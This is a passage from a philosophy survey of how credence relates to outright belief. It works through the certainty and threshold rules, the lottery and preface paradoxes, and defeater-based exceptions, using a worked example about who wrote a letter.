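The difficulty with evidence of credence 0 comes from defining conditional credence as a ratio. Bas van Fraassen (1995) and Horacio Arló-Costa (1999), whom Genin lists with Gärdenfors as supporters of the received view, instead treat conditional credences as basic. A person can then have a credence in X given E even when her credence in E is 0. The recipient might be certain that one of the four wrote the letter, but also have a credence of 0.7 that her cousin wrote it and 0.3 that her landlord did, given that none of the four did. If she learns that none of the four wrote it, she adopts those credences and gives up her belief that one of them did.

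Conditional credences also help when there are infinitely many possibilities. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Probability 1* (2015), Greco mentions a process that picks a real number between 0 and 1 at random. Each number has probability 0, so a person has credence 1, for each number, that it won't be picked. If she believed everything she had credence 1 in, she would believe of each number that it won't be picked, while also believing that one of them will be. In *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief* (2020), Williamson uses infinitely many coin tosses to make the related point that credence 1 can fall short of outright belief.

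To avoid this problem, van Fraassen defines full belief using belief cores. A proposition K is a core if, for any part of K, however small, and any region outside K, the person is certain that the truth lies in K given that it lies in one of the two. She fully believes whatever a core entails. In the random-number case, given that the number is either 0.3 or 0.5, each has credence 1/2, so no core can include one and leave out the other. The same holds for any two numbers, so the only core contains every number, and she fully believes only that some number will come up.

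This separates full belief from mere credence 1, but it answers only part of Roorda's case. A full belief still has credence 1, so the Fillmore propositions and the million-dollar bet are as much of a problem as before. The cousin's boast is also still a problem if the recipient gave it some credence beforehand.

### Certainty within a context

Clarke (2013), in *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)*, keeps the certainty rule and changes the account of credence. On this view, a person's credences depend partly on which possibilities she takes seriously at the time. Someone who isn't thinking about misprinted lists of presidents can have credence 1 that Fillmore was the 13th president. If someone offers her the million-dollar bet, she starts to think about misprints, so her credence drops below 1 and she stops believing that he was the 13th.

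Greco argues that this is not an ad hoc defense. Like Staffel, he thinks beliefs save effort by letting us ignore some possibilities. We then divide our credence among the remaining ones. These credences must add up to 1, so anything true in all the remaining possibilities gets credence 1.

Greco gives an example of a belief that comes and goes without new evidence against it. A friend tells you that a party starts at 8, and you believe her. Later you remember that it's a surprise party, so being late would be a disaster, and you check the invitation. On Greco's account, you conditioned on "the party starts at 8" when your friend told you, and later undid the update. If your credence never reached 1, you must have updated on something weaker, perhaps only that your friend said so. Greco objects that you might come to doubt that too, and that a person who never rules anything out has to spread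 her credences over too large a space to manage.

Greco defends a strong notion of belief, one that feels like knowledge to the believer. He grants that someone who says "yes, I believe so" when asked whether the bank is open on Saturday is expressing less than certainty. This concession makes his view easier to accept, but it means the view leaves out much of what people ordinarily call belief.

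Dodd (2016), in *Belief and certainty*, argues that belief requires credence 1 because of how beliefs combine with judgments of probability. Suppose Watson believes that Smith or Jones is the murderer and thinks that it probably wasn't Smith. He then seems committed to thinking that it was probably Jones. But if his credences are 0.45 for Smith, 0.45 for Jones and 0.10 for somebody else, he is 90% confident that it was Smith or Jones and 55% confident that it wasn't Smith, yet only 45% confident that it was Jones. The inference is guaranteed to hold only if his credence in "Smith or Jones" is 1.

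Dodd also answers each of Roorda's objections, though he is responding to other versions of them:

- **Unequal confidence.** Dodd believes that he is human and that smoking causes lung cancer, and he is surer of the first. He denies that both things are true of him at once. When he compares the two, he thinks of possible errors in the studies on smoking, and for that moment he no longer believes their conclusion.
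- **Bets.** An offer can change the credence it is supposed to measure. Dodd is very confident that he won't accept any bets this year, but it would be silly to expect him to bet on it.
- **Losing beliefs.** Conditioning may not be the only rational way to change one's mind. You see a jellybean that looks blue, and then notice that the lights are tinted blue. Your final opinion should be the same if you noticed the lights first. Jonathan Weisberg showed in 2009 that conditioning can't always respect this while also letting background beliefs affect what an experience supports.

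The reply about unequal confidence is the least convincing. People say that they believe two things and, at the same time, that they are surer of one, as Keefe does about London being in England and Bern being in Switzerland. They don't seem to mean that they have just lost one of those beliefs. Weisberg's result is a good reason not to treat conditioning as universal, but it doesn't show how a person should decide which certainties to give up.

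### What is left for the rule to do

If credences are the same in every context, the certainty rule is the strongest possible version of the claim that credence settles belief, because it leaves no threshold to argue about. But people would then have very few beliefs.

Context-relative credences change this. Suppose the recipient's credences in a context are her overall credences conditioned on the possibilities she takes seriously there. Clarke's framework also has both a global credence function and local ones, though Clarke treats the local ones as basic.

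| Possibilities taken seriously | Credences in that context | Strongest belief |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Ann 0.50, Ben 0.30, Cara 0.15, Dan 0.05 | Ann, Ben, Cara or Dan |
| Ann, Ben, Cara | Ann 0.526, Ben 0.316, Cara 0.158 | Ann, Ben or Cara |
| Ann, Ben | Ann 0.625, Ben 0.375 | Ann or Ben |
| Cara, Dan | Cara 0.75, Dan 0.25 | Cara or Dan |

There are fifteen sets of suspects she could take seriously, and each gives a different one of the fifteen consistent belief states, though her overall credences stay the same. Given her credences in the context, the rule fixes her beliefs without any parameter, but those credences depend on which possibilities are live. The selection of live possibilities therefore functions as a parameter, and stakes, among other things, could affect it.

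Greco's account reverses the order of explanation. A person's beliefs fix the space of possibilities over which her credences are spread, so a rule that derives her beliefs from those credences only recovers the beliefs that fixed the space. Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, a reply to Gärdenfors, similarly holds that a person's credences come from her full beliefs together with a confirmational commitment, a standing policy for what credences to have given any body of full beliefs. But Greco notes that Levi rejects the idea that practical considerations should decide which possibilities count as serious.

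So the theory needs an account of what makes a possibility live, and Keefe doubts that Clarke can give one. If only the possibilities a person is consciously attending to are live, there are too few to support fine-grained credences. If possibilities she considers implicitly also count, we have to identify them by how she would respond if someone raised them, and raising a possibility can itself change the context. Keefe makes the same point about bets. Even when nobody is offering her the bet, she doesn't think it fair to risk everything she owns to win a pound if Strasbourg is in France, so it is hard to see how her credence could be 1 until someone offers it.

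She adds that confidence doesn't always vary with the range of possibilities someone takes seriously. A pessimist and an optimist may have the same unlikely disaster in mind, and only the pessimist is troubled by it. An author who works through the ways a claim in her book could be false may end up more confident of it. Clarke could reply that the optimist has thought of the disaster without taking it seriously, but he would then need to define "taking seriously" as something other than just having some doubt. Keefe expects any line between the possibilities someone takes seriously and those they have only thought of to be vague or arbitrary, and avoiding an arbitrary line was the main reason for putting the threshold at 1.

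## Believing whatever passes a fixed threshold

The certainty rule secures closure by leaving people with very few beliefs, so the obvious remedy is to require less than certainty. Under the threshold rule, a person believes a proposition exactly when her credence in it reaches a fixed level t, strictly between 1/2 and 1. If t were 1/2 or lower, someone who thinks a coin is fair would believe both that it will land heads and that it will land tails.

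Foley calls this view the Lockean thesis, after Book IV of John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, where Locke discusses how firmly people should assent to what is merely probable. The link is loose because Locke describes degrees of assent from full assurance down to doubt but doesn't mark a point where belief begins.

### One threshold or many

Genin distinguishes two versions of the Lockean thesis. According to the strong thesis, a single threshold fits the credences and beliefs of every rational person. According to the weak thesis, some threshold fits each rational combination of credences and beliefs, but different combinations may have different thresholds. The strong thesis doesn't specify the threshold, so it covers a family of rules, from a very permissive one at 0.51 to a strict one at 0.99.

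The weak thesis allows any threshold strictly between 1/2 and 1, so seven different sets of beliefs fit the recipient's credences (0.50 for Ann, 0.30 for Ben, 0.15 for Cara and 0.05 for Dan). In the smallest set she believes only what she took for granted, and in the largest she believes even "Ann or Dan", at 0.55. But the thesis still rules out some sets, because if she believes one proposition, she must also believe every proposition she gives more credence. For example, she can't believe "Ann or Cara" (0.65) unless she also believes "not Ben" (0.70) and "Ann or Ben" (0.80).

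### The letter at different thresholds

The threshold rule tests propositions one at a time, so it returns a list of beliefs. For each of four thresholds, the table shows the conjunction of everything on that list except "Ann, Ben, Cara or Dan", which always passes.

| Threshold | Propositions that pass | Their conjunction | Credence in the conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | not Dan | Ann, Ben or Cara | 0.95 |
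| 0.85 | not Dan; not Cara | Ann or Ben | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | not Dan; not Cara; Ann or Ben | Ann or Ben | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | not Dan; not Cara; Ann or Ben; not Ben | Ann | 0.50 |

With a threshold of 0.90 or 0.80, the conjunction of the recipient's beliefs also passes, so her beliefs obey closure. At 0.85 she believes that Dan didn't write the letter and that Cara didn't, but not that Ann or Ben wrote it. At 0.70 she believes "Ann or Ben" and "not Ben" without believing "Ann". If we require closure here, she must believe that Ann wrote the letter at a credence of only 0.50, and the threshold was supposed to exclude such beliefs.

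The conjunction contains exactly the answers with a credence above 1 − t. If an answer's credence is 1 − t or less, its negation reaches t, so the conjunction excludes it. If an answer's credence is above 1 − t, every proposition that leaves it out falls short of t, so nothing on the list excludes it. When t is 0.70, for example, the conjunction excludes Ben, whose credence is exactly 0.30.

So closure can push the strongest belief down to a credence barely above 1 − t, even when the threshold is strict. If no answer has a credence above 1 − t, every answer is ruled out and the conjunction is a contradiction. The recipient avoids this because she gives Ann a credence of 0.50. If she gave each of the four suspects 0.25 instead, then at a threshold of 0.75 she would believe of each one that he or she didn't write the letter, while being certain that one of them did.

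### The lottery paradox

Henry Kyburg described the general problem in 1961. Suppose a fair lottery has N tickets, exactly one of which will win. A person's credence that ticket 1 will lose is 1 − 1/N, which meets the threshold t when N is at least 1/(1 − t). She then believes that ticket 1 will lose, and she believes the same of every other ticket. By closure she believes that every ticket will lose, but she also believes that one will win.

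Raising the threshold just increases the number of tickets needed to produce the contradiction, from 10 at a threshold of 0.9 to 100 at 0.99 and a million at 0.999999. Only a threshold of 1 avoids the contradiction in every lottery, and that is the same as the certainty rule.

The bound is exact. If a question has fewer than 1/(1 − t) answers, the most probable answer must have a credence above 1 − t, so it is not ruled out and the conjunction is consistent. With four suspects, any threshold above 0.75 guarantees consistency whatever the credences are.

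This makes the closed version of the rule, unlike the certainty rule, depend on how finely the person divides the possibilities. Suppose the recipient also wonders on which of ten days the writer posted the letter, and thinks each day equally likely whoever the writer was. She now has forty possibilities, and the most probable ones (Ann on a particular day) each have a credence of only 0.05. At a threshold of 0.90, the conjunction of her beliefs changes from "Ann, Ben or Cara" to a contradiction, though her credence in "not Dan" is still 0.95. Without closure, she still believes "not Dan", but then the threshold rule doesn't fit Mierzewski's definition of an acceptance rule.

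The weak thesis lets a person keep closure without the contradiction by using a higher threshold for a bigger lottery. With N tickets, any threshold above 1 − 1/N means she doesn't believe of any particular ticket that it will lose. But then whether she believes her own ticket will lose depends on whether she has raised her threshold enough for the number of tickets, and we would like some independent reason for her to do so. Leitgeb's stability theory sets the threshold at the probability of the strongest proposition she believes, while other theories keep the threshold fixed and add exceptions for cases like the lottery.

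### The preface paradox

David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, is harder to dismiss than the lottery paradox, which one might answer by saying that nobody should believe a ticket will lose, only that it very probably will. In it, an author has checked every claim in her book and believes each one. She also knows that careful authors make mistakes, so she believes, and writes in her preface, that the book contains an error.

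Kowalewska (2021) calculates in *Reasoning Without the Conjunction Closure* that fifty independent claims, each with a probability of 0.95, have a 0.077 probability of all being true. An author with these credences in her book's fifty claims has a credence of 0.923 that the book contains an error. If the threshold for belief is 0.90, she believes each claim and also believes that at least one is false.

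A slightly higher threshold removes the contradiction but gives a worse result. Let each possibility specify which of the fifty claims are true. The possibility that all of them are true has a credence of 0.077, and every other possibility has a credence of about 0.004 or less. At a threshold of 0.95, the author rules out every possibility with a credence of 0.05 or less. Her beliefs together then imply that her book has no errors, although her credence in that is only 0.077.

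A defender of closure might give up the claim that high credence is enough for belief. The author then need not believe that her book contains an error. But if she still believes each claim and her beliefs obey closure, she believes that the whole book is true even though she thinks it is twelve times as likely to be false. Kowalewska, crediting Alex Worsnip, points out that this means giving up even the modest requirement that nobody should believe something she thinks less likely than not.

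Others suggest that the author believes each claim while she considers it alone, but not when she considers all of them together. Kowalewska objects that a person might then drop a belief just because she had thought about her other beliefs, even unrelated ones. *The Hardest Paradox for Closure* (Smith 2020) discusses a newer puzzle from Backes and Praolini that combines elements of the lottery and the preface, and that may be a more serious problem for closure.

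### Giving up conjunction

Kyburg concluded that rational people need not believe the conjunction of their beliefs, and he called the insistence that they must "conjunctivitis". Foley agrees with him. On their view, the author should believe each of her fifty claims and also that one of them is wrong. Each belief has good support, and none stands out as the one to drop.

A person who takes this advice still believes whatever each of her beliefs entails by itself, because a proposition is always at least as probable as anything that entails it. She never believes both a proposition and its negation, and her beliefs can contradict one another only in large groups. Suppose k of her beliefs can't all be true. At least one of them is false in every possibility, so her credences in their negations add up to at least 1. Each negation has a credence of at most 1 − t, so k must be at least 1/(1 −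 t), the same number as in the lottery. At a threshold of 0.99, any ninety-nine or fewer of her beliefs are consistent.

She does lose the right to combine premises automatically, and Kowalewska gives a comic example. A man agrees to go for a walk if he has a free afternoon and the weather is good. He believes that he will be free tomorrow, and he believes that the weather will be good. When his friend proposes tomorrow, he protests that he never said he believed that both would be true.

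Kowalewska nonetheless sides with those who drop closure. People can still believe conjunctions without it, and most everyday conjunctions are short. Ten independent propositions with a probability of 0.99 each have a joint probability of about 0.90, which might well be high enough for belief. Fifty with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.005, and it seems right not to believe their conjunction. She compares the way small risks add up to a rounding error in the Patriot missile system defending American troops in Dhahran in 1991. The system's clock was off by about a ten-millionth of a second at each tick, and after 100 hours the errors had added up to a third of a second. The system missed an incoming Scud, which killed 28 people.

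This is a good defence of the man's refusal in principle, but he still has to know which conjunctions are safe. Suppose that his threshold is 0.90 and that his free time and the weather are independent. If his credence in each is 0.95, his credence in both is 0.9025, and he should believe the conjunction. If his credence in each is 0.93, his credence in both is about 0.865, and he shouldn't. He has the same two beliefs in either case, so he can't tell from them which case he is in. Kowalewska proposes that people use a small number of confidence levels instead of exact probabilities. That seems workable, but confidence levels are a coarse kind of credence, so outright beliefs still wouldn't save people from having to track their confidence.

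Foley answers that people can reason from attitudes other than belief, such as accepting a claim for some purpose. Kowalewska worries that belief would then have very little role in reasoning. She also suspects that the same paradoxes would arise for whatever replaced it. If a scientist accepts each of fifty claims for the purposes of an argument, she presumably accepts their conjunction too, though accepting it doesn't make it any more probable. Foley can reply that acceptance, unlike belief, doesn't require high probability. This is fair, but the useful inferences then depend on a state that the threshold rule doesn't describe.

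Giving up conjunction also means giving up modus ponens, the inference from "X" and "if X then Y" to "Y". Logicians usually treat "if X then Y" as true whenever X is false or Y is true. On that reading, "if Ann or Ben wrote it, then Ann did" is equivalent to "not Ben". At a threshold of 0.70, the recipient believes this conditional and "Ann or Ben", but she doesn't believe "Ann". According to *From McGee's puzzle to the Lottery Paradox*, a well-known example by Vann McGee can be used to show the same thing. Before the American election of 1980, polls put Ronald Reagan far ahead of Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People had good reason to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won and it wasn't Reagan, it would be Anderson, but they had no good reason to believe that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would.

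### Learning what one already believes

The paradoxes concern a person's beliefs at one time. Leitgeb argues in *The Review Paradox* (2013), which he presents as a sequel to the preface paradox, that people who don't close their beliefs under conjunction also pay a price over time. His argument relies on three assumptions about a rational person:

- If she has the same credence in two propositions, she believes both or neither.
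- When she learns something, she updates her credences by conditioning.
- If she learns something that she already believes, her beliefs stay the same.

Suppose she believes A and believes B, and then learns A. Her new credence in B is her old credence in B given A. Her new credence in "A and B" is the same number, because she is now certain of A. So she believes both B and "A and B", or neither. Learning A hasn't changed her beliefs, so she still believes B, and therefore believes "A and B". She must also have believed "A and B" before she learned A. The three assumptions therefore imply that belief is closed under conjunction.

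The threshold rule satisfies the assumption about equal credences, and its defenders normally accept conditioning. They therefore have to deny that learning what one already believes leaves one's beliefs unchanged. At a threshold of 0.70, for example, the recipient believes "Ann or Ben" (0.80) and "not Ben" (0.70). A reliable colleague then confirms that the writer was Ann or Ben. Her credences become 0.625 for Ann and 0.375 for Ben, so her credence in "not Ben" falls to 0.625 and she stops believing it.

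A defender of the threshold can say that someone who believes a proposition at 0.80 still has some doubt about it, so she learns something when evidence removes that doubt. This reply is quite persuasive when the evidence adds a belief. If the author of the fifty claims has a threshold of 0.95 and a reviewer confirms her first claim, her credence in "claims one and two" rises from 0.9025 to 0.95, and she begins to believe it. Nothing seems wrong with that. The reply is less persuasive when the evidence removes a belief. If the recipient had been treating "Ann or Ben" as true in her reasoning, she should already have taken it into account when she decided that Ben was innocent. The dispute depends on whether believing a proposition involves taking it for granted. Leitgeb's third assumption is natural if it does, but there is little reason to accept the assumption if believing something is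 only being confident of it.

### Where a threshold could come from

Even if these objections can be answered, the rule needs a value for t. One way to set it is to compare the expected value of believing a proposition with that of having no belief about it. Suppose a true belief has value R, a false one has value −W, and having no belief has value 0. If a person's credence in a proposition is c, the expected value of believing it is cR − (1 − c)W. This is positive when c is greater than W/(R + W), so that is her threshold. If a false belief is twice as bad as a true one is good, the threshold is 2/3. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.8, and if it is nine times as bad, 0.9.

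Dorst (2019), in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, uses this result to defend the threshold rule and credits Kenny Easwaran, who published it in 2016, with proving it first. Dorst wants to explain beliefs in terms of credences, whereas Easwaran wants to explain talk of credences in terms of beliefs. Dorst also argues that W must be greater than R. Otherwise, someone could believe both "heads" and "tails" about a fair coin toss, be sure that one belief was right and the other wrong, and do at least as well as someone who believed neither.

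Here is the calculation for the letter, with R = 1 and W = 2:

| Proposition | Credence | Expected value of believing it |
|---|---|---|
| Not Dan | 0.95 | +0.85 |
| Not Cara | 0.85 | +0.55 |
| Ann or Ben | 0.80 | +0.40 |
| Not Ben | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Ann or Cara | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| Ann or Dan | 0.55 | −0.35 |
| Ann | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The recipient does best if she believes the top four propositions, for a total of 1.90. These beliefs don't obey closure, because they entail "Ann", which isn't among them. If she added "Ann" and everything that follows from it, her total would drop to 1.00. If she dropped "not Ben" instead, it would be 1.80, the highest possible with beliefs that obey closure. So on this way of counting, obeying closure lowers her best total by 0.10.

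Carl Hempel in 1962, and later Levi and Patrick Maher, asked nearly the same question about what someone should believe given the value of getting things right. They reached a different answer because they considered only belief states that met some further condition, such as closure. According to Dorst, this is the only reason they did not arrive at the threshold rule. He thinks that anyone who wants to derive the norms of belief from accuracy should not rule out any belief states in advance.

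The calculation above assumes that the value of a set of beliefs is the sum of the values of the individual beliefs. A defender of closure could object that beliefs may be valuable partly because they fit together. Dorst replies that the result doesn't need the assumption. Whatever else a person believes, she can compare her present beliefs with the same beliefs plus one more. The added belief makes her more accurate if it is true and less accurate if it is false, so there is still a credence above which she should add it. This reply works only if she could always rationally hold the larger set of beliefs. Someone who accepts closure denies that, so the derivation is unlikely to persuade anyone who already considers closure non-negotiable.

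The derivation also doesn't settle what the threshold should be. A threshold of t means that a false belief is t/(1 − t) times as bad as a true one is good, so every threshold between 1/2 and 1 matches some view of how bad errors are. A person who thought 0.9 arbitrary may find it equally arbitrary that errors are nine times as bad as truths are good. Still, the derivation helps, because we can at least discuss how bad a mistake would be. But the answer seems likely to vary with the subject and the occasion, which favours the weak thesis over the strong one.

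Dorst accepts this and lets the values depend on the proposition and the context. He imagines that Steve holds 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery and that 520 other people hold one each. If someone asks who you think will win, the natural answer is Steve, although your credence that he will win is only 0.48. If they ask whether you think Steve will win or lose, the natural answer is that he will lose. On Dorst's account, asking who will win reduces the penalty for naming the wrong person. With R = 1, the penalty has to fall from 2 to about 0.92 to bring the threshold down to 0.48. If Steve had only 5 tickets, the penalty would have to fall to 1/199, so most people would say they had no idea unless the questioner made it clear that a wild guess would do.

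### How much confidence ordinary belief takes

Dorst's examples suggest that people count as believing things on quite weak evidence. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016), in *Belief is weak*, defend this as a claim about the everyday notion of belief. They deny that a person needs as much evidence to believe something as to assert it. On their view, thinking it likely may be enough.

Hawthorne and his colleagues conclude that "think" and "believe" express weak attitudes. They point out that "It's raining, but I'm not sure it's raining" sounds wrong, while "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure" sounds fine. They also note that "I don't think she's coming" normally means that the speaker thinks she isn't coming, just as "I don't want to go" normally means that the speaker wants not to go. Verbs for strong attitudes, such as "need" and "command", are not usually read this way, and neither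 are "is sure" and "is certain". "I don't need to go", for example, doesn't mean that the speaker needs not to.

The threshold can apparently fall below a half. In an example that Dorst takes from them, three horses have chances of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 of winning, and anyone asked which one they think will win names the first. But Dorst also imagines a study that gives a probability of 0.9 to the existence of a new fundamental particle. He would say that he doesn't yet think the particle exists and that physicists need more data. He would, however, say that he thinks a coin will land heads at least once in three tosses, which has a probability of 0.875. If these judgements are right, no single probability is the threshold for ordinary belief, and the strong Lockean thesis is false of belief in the ordinary sense.

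Clarke (2022), in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, disputes the evidence. He argues that someone who says "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure" is usually softening the claim that it is raining rather than reporting a state of mind. Hawthorne and his colleagues had objected that this would open too wide a gap between what the words mean and what speakers use them for. Clarke answers that a remark can be acceptable because of what it suggests, even when it is literally false. Abraham Lincoln supposedly asked the congressman Thaddeus Stevens whether Simon Cameron would steal, and Stevens said that Cameron would not steal a red-hot stove. Stevens conveyed that Cameron was a thief, even if Cameron would in fact have stolen the stove. Likewise, "I believe it's raining" might be a good way to express mild confidence, even if the speaker doesn't, strictly speaking, believe it.

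The hedging explanation doesn't fit questions well, though. Dorst observes that people will readily say which contestant they think will win, but not which one they are confident will win. If "think" were strong and the question merely polite, we would expect people to answer the question about confidence just as readily. Clarke also has a reply that doesn't depend on hedging. English has other ordinary expressions for attributing belief, and several of them fail the tests that Hawthorne and his colleagues used to show that "think" is weak. So even if "think" and "believe" stand for a weak attitude, people may also have an ordinary concept of strong belief. Clarke grants that this only defeats an argument against strong belief and doesn't show that the ordinary concept is strong.

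How much this matters for the threshold rule depends on which attitude the rule is about. If it is about the weak one, Foley's willingness to give up closure is much easier to accept, since nobody expects a person who makes a best guess about each of ten races to think that all ten guesses are right. If it is about the strong attitude, which a person relies on when she plans and argues, low thresholds for "think" don't help defend it, and the walker who refuses to combine his two beliefs still needs an excuse.

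## Adding exceptions to the threshold

Kyburg and Foley keep the threshold and give up closure. Other epistemologists prefer to keep closure, and some have tried to save most of the threshold rule by adding an exception. On their proposals, a credence above t is enough for belief unless a further condition, called a defeater, applies. Ideally, the defeater applies to "ticket 1 will lose" and to very little else.

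Ryan (1996), in *The epistemic virtues of consistency*, explains why one might want such an exception. Someone who knows that her beliefs are inconsistent knows that at least one of them is mistaken, and Ryan thinks that continuing to hold them all only makes things worse. She concludes that a ticket holder isn't justified in believing of any ticket that it will lose. Ryan defends this answer against philosophers who had rejected it because it seemed to lead to scepticism.

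Douven and Williamson (2006), in *Generalizing the Lottery Paradox*, give exact versions of three exceptions. Each describes when a proposition X with a credence above t does not qualify for belief:

- John Pollock's (1995) exception covers X if X belongs to a minimally inconsistent set of propositions that all have credences above t. A set is minimally inconsistent if its members can't all be true but removing any one of them would make the rest consistent.
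- Ryan's exception covers X if X belongs to a set whose members all have credences above t, while the credence that all of them are true is not above t.
- Igor Douven's (2002) exception covers X if X belongs to a "probabilistically self-undermining" set. Each member has a credence above t, but that credence falls to t or below on the supposition that all the other members are true.

Suppose the threshold is 0.90 and someone holds a ticket in a fair lottery with 100 tickets. Their credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.99, and they have the same credence for every other ticket. These hundred propositions can't all be true, though any ninety-nine of them can, so Pollock's exception covers each one. Ryan's exception also covers each one, because the credence that all of them are true is 0. If the other ninety-nine tickets lose, ticket 1 must win, so the credence that it loses drops from 0.99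 to 0, and Douven's exception applies as well. The ticket holder therefore isn't permitted to believe that any particular ticket will lose, and closure leads to no contradiction.

The exceptions give different results for the letter. The table treats each proposal as a complete rule, adds whatever follows logically from the resulting beliefs, and exempts certainties.

| Threshold | Strongest belief with Pollock's or Douven's exception | Strongest belief with Ryan's exception |
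|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Ann, Ben or Cara | Ann, Ben or Cara |
| 0.82 | Ann or Ben | Ann, Ben, Cara or Dan |
| 0.75 | Ann or Ben | Ann or Ben |
| 0.68 | Ann | Ann, Ben, Cara or Dan |

With the threshold at 0.82, the recipient's credences in "not Dan" (0.95) and "not Cara" (0.85) are both high enough for belief, but her credence that both are true is only 0.80. Ryan's exception therefore stops her from believing either. Pollock's doesn't, because the two are consistent. Douven's doesn't either, because supposing that Cara is innocent lowers the credence in "not Dan" only to 0.94, which is still above the threshold. With the threshold at 0.68, Pollock's and Douven's exceptions let her believe that Ann wrote the letter, though her credence in this is only 0.50. These exceptions prevent contradictory beliefs but not improbable ones. Ryan's prevents both, but it has the odd result that lowering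 the threshold from 0.90 to 0.82 makes her lose her belief in "not Dan".

Ryan's exception, as Douven and Williamson word it, has a worse problem. Suppose the recipient also thinks about the lottery, and we add "not Dan" to the hundred propositions about losing tickets. Every member of this larger set has a credence above 0.90, and they can't all be true, so the exception covers "not Dan". The same reasoning works for any proposition with a credence above 0.90, even one she is certain of, which is why the table has to exempt certainties. Pollock avoids this problem by requiring the set to be minimally inconsistent, which rules out the larger set because the hundred propositions already contradict each other without "not Dan".

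### Korb's example

*The Collapse of Collective Defeat* (Korb 1992) showed that requiring minimality is not enough. For any uncertain proposition A above the threshold, we can form the proposition "not A, or this ticket loses" for each ticket. For example, A could be "Dan did not write the letter", where the recipient thinks the lottery has nothing to do with the letter. The new propositions are then "Dan wrote the letter, or ticket 1 loses", and so on up to ticket 100.

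1. Each new proposition has a credence above 0.90. "Ticket 1 loses" already has 0.99, and adding "Dan wrote the letter" as an alternative raises this to 0.9905.
2. If Dan wrote the letter, all hundred new propositions are true. They are therefore consistent with each other.
3. If Dan didn't write it, they are all true only if every ticket loses, which is impossible. So the hundred propositions and "not Dan" together are inconsistent.
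4. Removing any one of the hundred makes the rest consistent with "not Dan", since Ann may have written the letter and the ticket left out may have won.

These 101 propositions therefore form a minimally inconsistent set, so Pollock's exception covers "not Dan". Douven's exception covers it too. If the hundred new propositions are true, Dan wrote the letter, so supposing them true lowers the credence in "not Dan" to 0. If "not Dan" and ninety-nine of the new propositions are true, the remaining ticket wins, so supposing those true lowers the credence in the last proposition to 0.

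The argument works for any A with a credence above the threshold but below 1, given a large enough lottery. It fails when A is certain. The recipient has then ruled out every possibility in which A is false, so the hundred propositions are jointly inconsistent even without A, and A isn't in the minimal set. With these exceptions, high credence guarantees belief only for certainties, so the threshold rule again becomes the certainty rule.

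The example works without a lottery. Suppose the recipient wonders again on which of the ten days the writer posted the letter. The thirty possibilities that combine Ann, Ben or Cara with a day each have a credence of 0.05 or less, so their negations each have a credence of at least 0.95. Together with "not Dan", these negations form a minimally inconsistent set. So wondering about the day would make the recipient lose her belief that Dan is innocent. This result is much closer to scepticism than Ryan's remark about lottery tickets suggests.

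The exceptions also rule out too many beliefs in the preface case. At a threshold of 0.90, the author's fifty claims all pass, and so does the proposition that at least one of them is false. These fifty-one propositions are minimally inconsistent, and each exception applies to every claim in the book. Suspending judgement about a lottery ticket seems sensible, but an author who carefully checked her claims should surely be able to believe some of them. Pollock argues in *The Paradox of the Preface* that his rule can handle this case too.

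Unlike the version above, Pollock's full proposal applies only to "projectible" propositions, a notion related to Nelson Goodman's work on which generalisations we can extend from observed cases to new ones. This restriction might plausibly exclude artificial disjunctions like "Dan wrote the letter, or ticket 1 loses". But Douven and Williamson complain that Pollock never defines projectibility precisely. If it depends on more than a person's credences and the logical relations between propositions, the rule is no longer a function of credence alone.

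### Why rewording the exception doesn't help

Douven and Williamson prove a theorem meant to rule out exceptions that avoid these problems. It covers a large class of conditions, including any that could be written in the language of logic, set theory and probability.

The theorem concerns structural properties of propositions. Some relabellings of the possibilities preserve every proposition's probability and all the logical relations between propositions. A property is structural if, under every such relabelling, a proposition has it exactly when its counterpart does. Having a credence above 0.90 and belonging to a minimally inconsistent set are structural properties, but being about Dan isn't. Combining structural properties with "and", "not" and "every" always produces another structural property, so an exception built this way is structural however complicated it is.

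The theorem assumes that there are finitely many equally probable possibilities, and that the conjunction of any two rationally acceptable propositions is also rationally acceptable. Under these assumptions, if a structural condition is sufficient for a proposition to be acceptable, and even one proposition with a probability below 1 meets it, then a contradiction is acceptable.

The letter illustrates the proof. Suppose the four suspects drew a card to decide who would write it, from a pack of twenty with ten cards for Ann, six for Ben, three for Cara and one for Dan. The recipient's credences in the four suspects stay the same, but she can also consider which card they drew, and the twenty possibilities are equally probable. Let Dan's card be number 20, and suppose some structural condition allows her to believe "not Dan", that is, "they didn't draw card 20". Swapping the labels of cards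 20 and 1 changes no probabilities, so the condition also allows her to believe that they didn't draw card 1. The same goes for every other card. By closure, she may believe that they drew none of the twenty cards.

The general proof works the same way. An uncertain proposition is false in at least one possibility. Swapping that possibility with each of the others in turn gives a series of counterparts, each false in a different possibility. The conjunction of the original proposition and its counterparts is therefore false in every possibility.

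Douven and Williamson also consider weaker assumptions, such as requiring closure only when the conjunction is consistent. The recipient could then combine "not card 1", "not card 2" and so on up to "not card 19", and believe that they drew card 20, to which she gives credence 0.05. With a million cards, she could believe something with a probability of one in a million. Adding conditions about how a credence became high doesn't help if the person learns by conditioning, because she may end up believing something to which she gives credence 0.

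The force of this result depends on the assumption that the possibilities are equally probable. *The Lottery Paradox Generalized?*, a reply to Douven and Williamson, argues that the theorem does not generalise their argument against the three exceptions and lacks the force they claim for it. The simple rule from the first section, which adds up the most probable answers until they reach a cutoff, shows why someone might think so. It is structural and obeys closure. When the recipient considers twenty cards, the rule treats them all as tied and returns no opinion, as the theorem requires. When she considers only the four names, it returns "Ann or Ben". A rule of this kind must therefore suspend judgement when all the possibilities are equally probable, but it can return uncertain beliefs when they aren't.

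Douven and Williamson say that the possibilities need only be specific enough for the purposes at hand, and that a good treatment of the lottery should work in the simplest cases. This seems fair, but it means that a defender of a structural rule has to accept that the recipient may stop believing "Ann or Ben" when she starts to wonder about the cards, even though her credence in it is still 0.80.

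### Credences as votes

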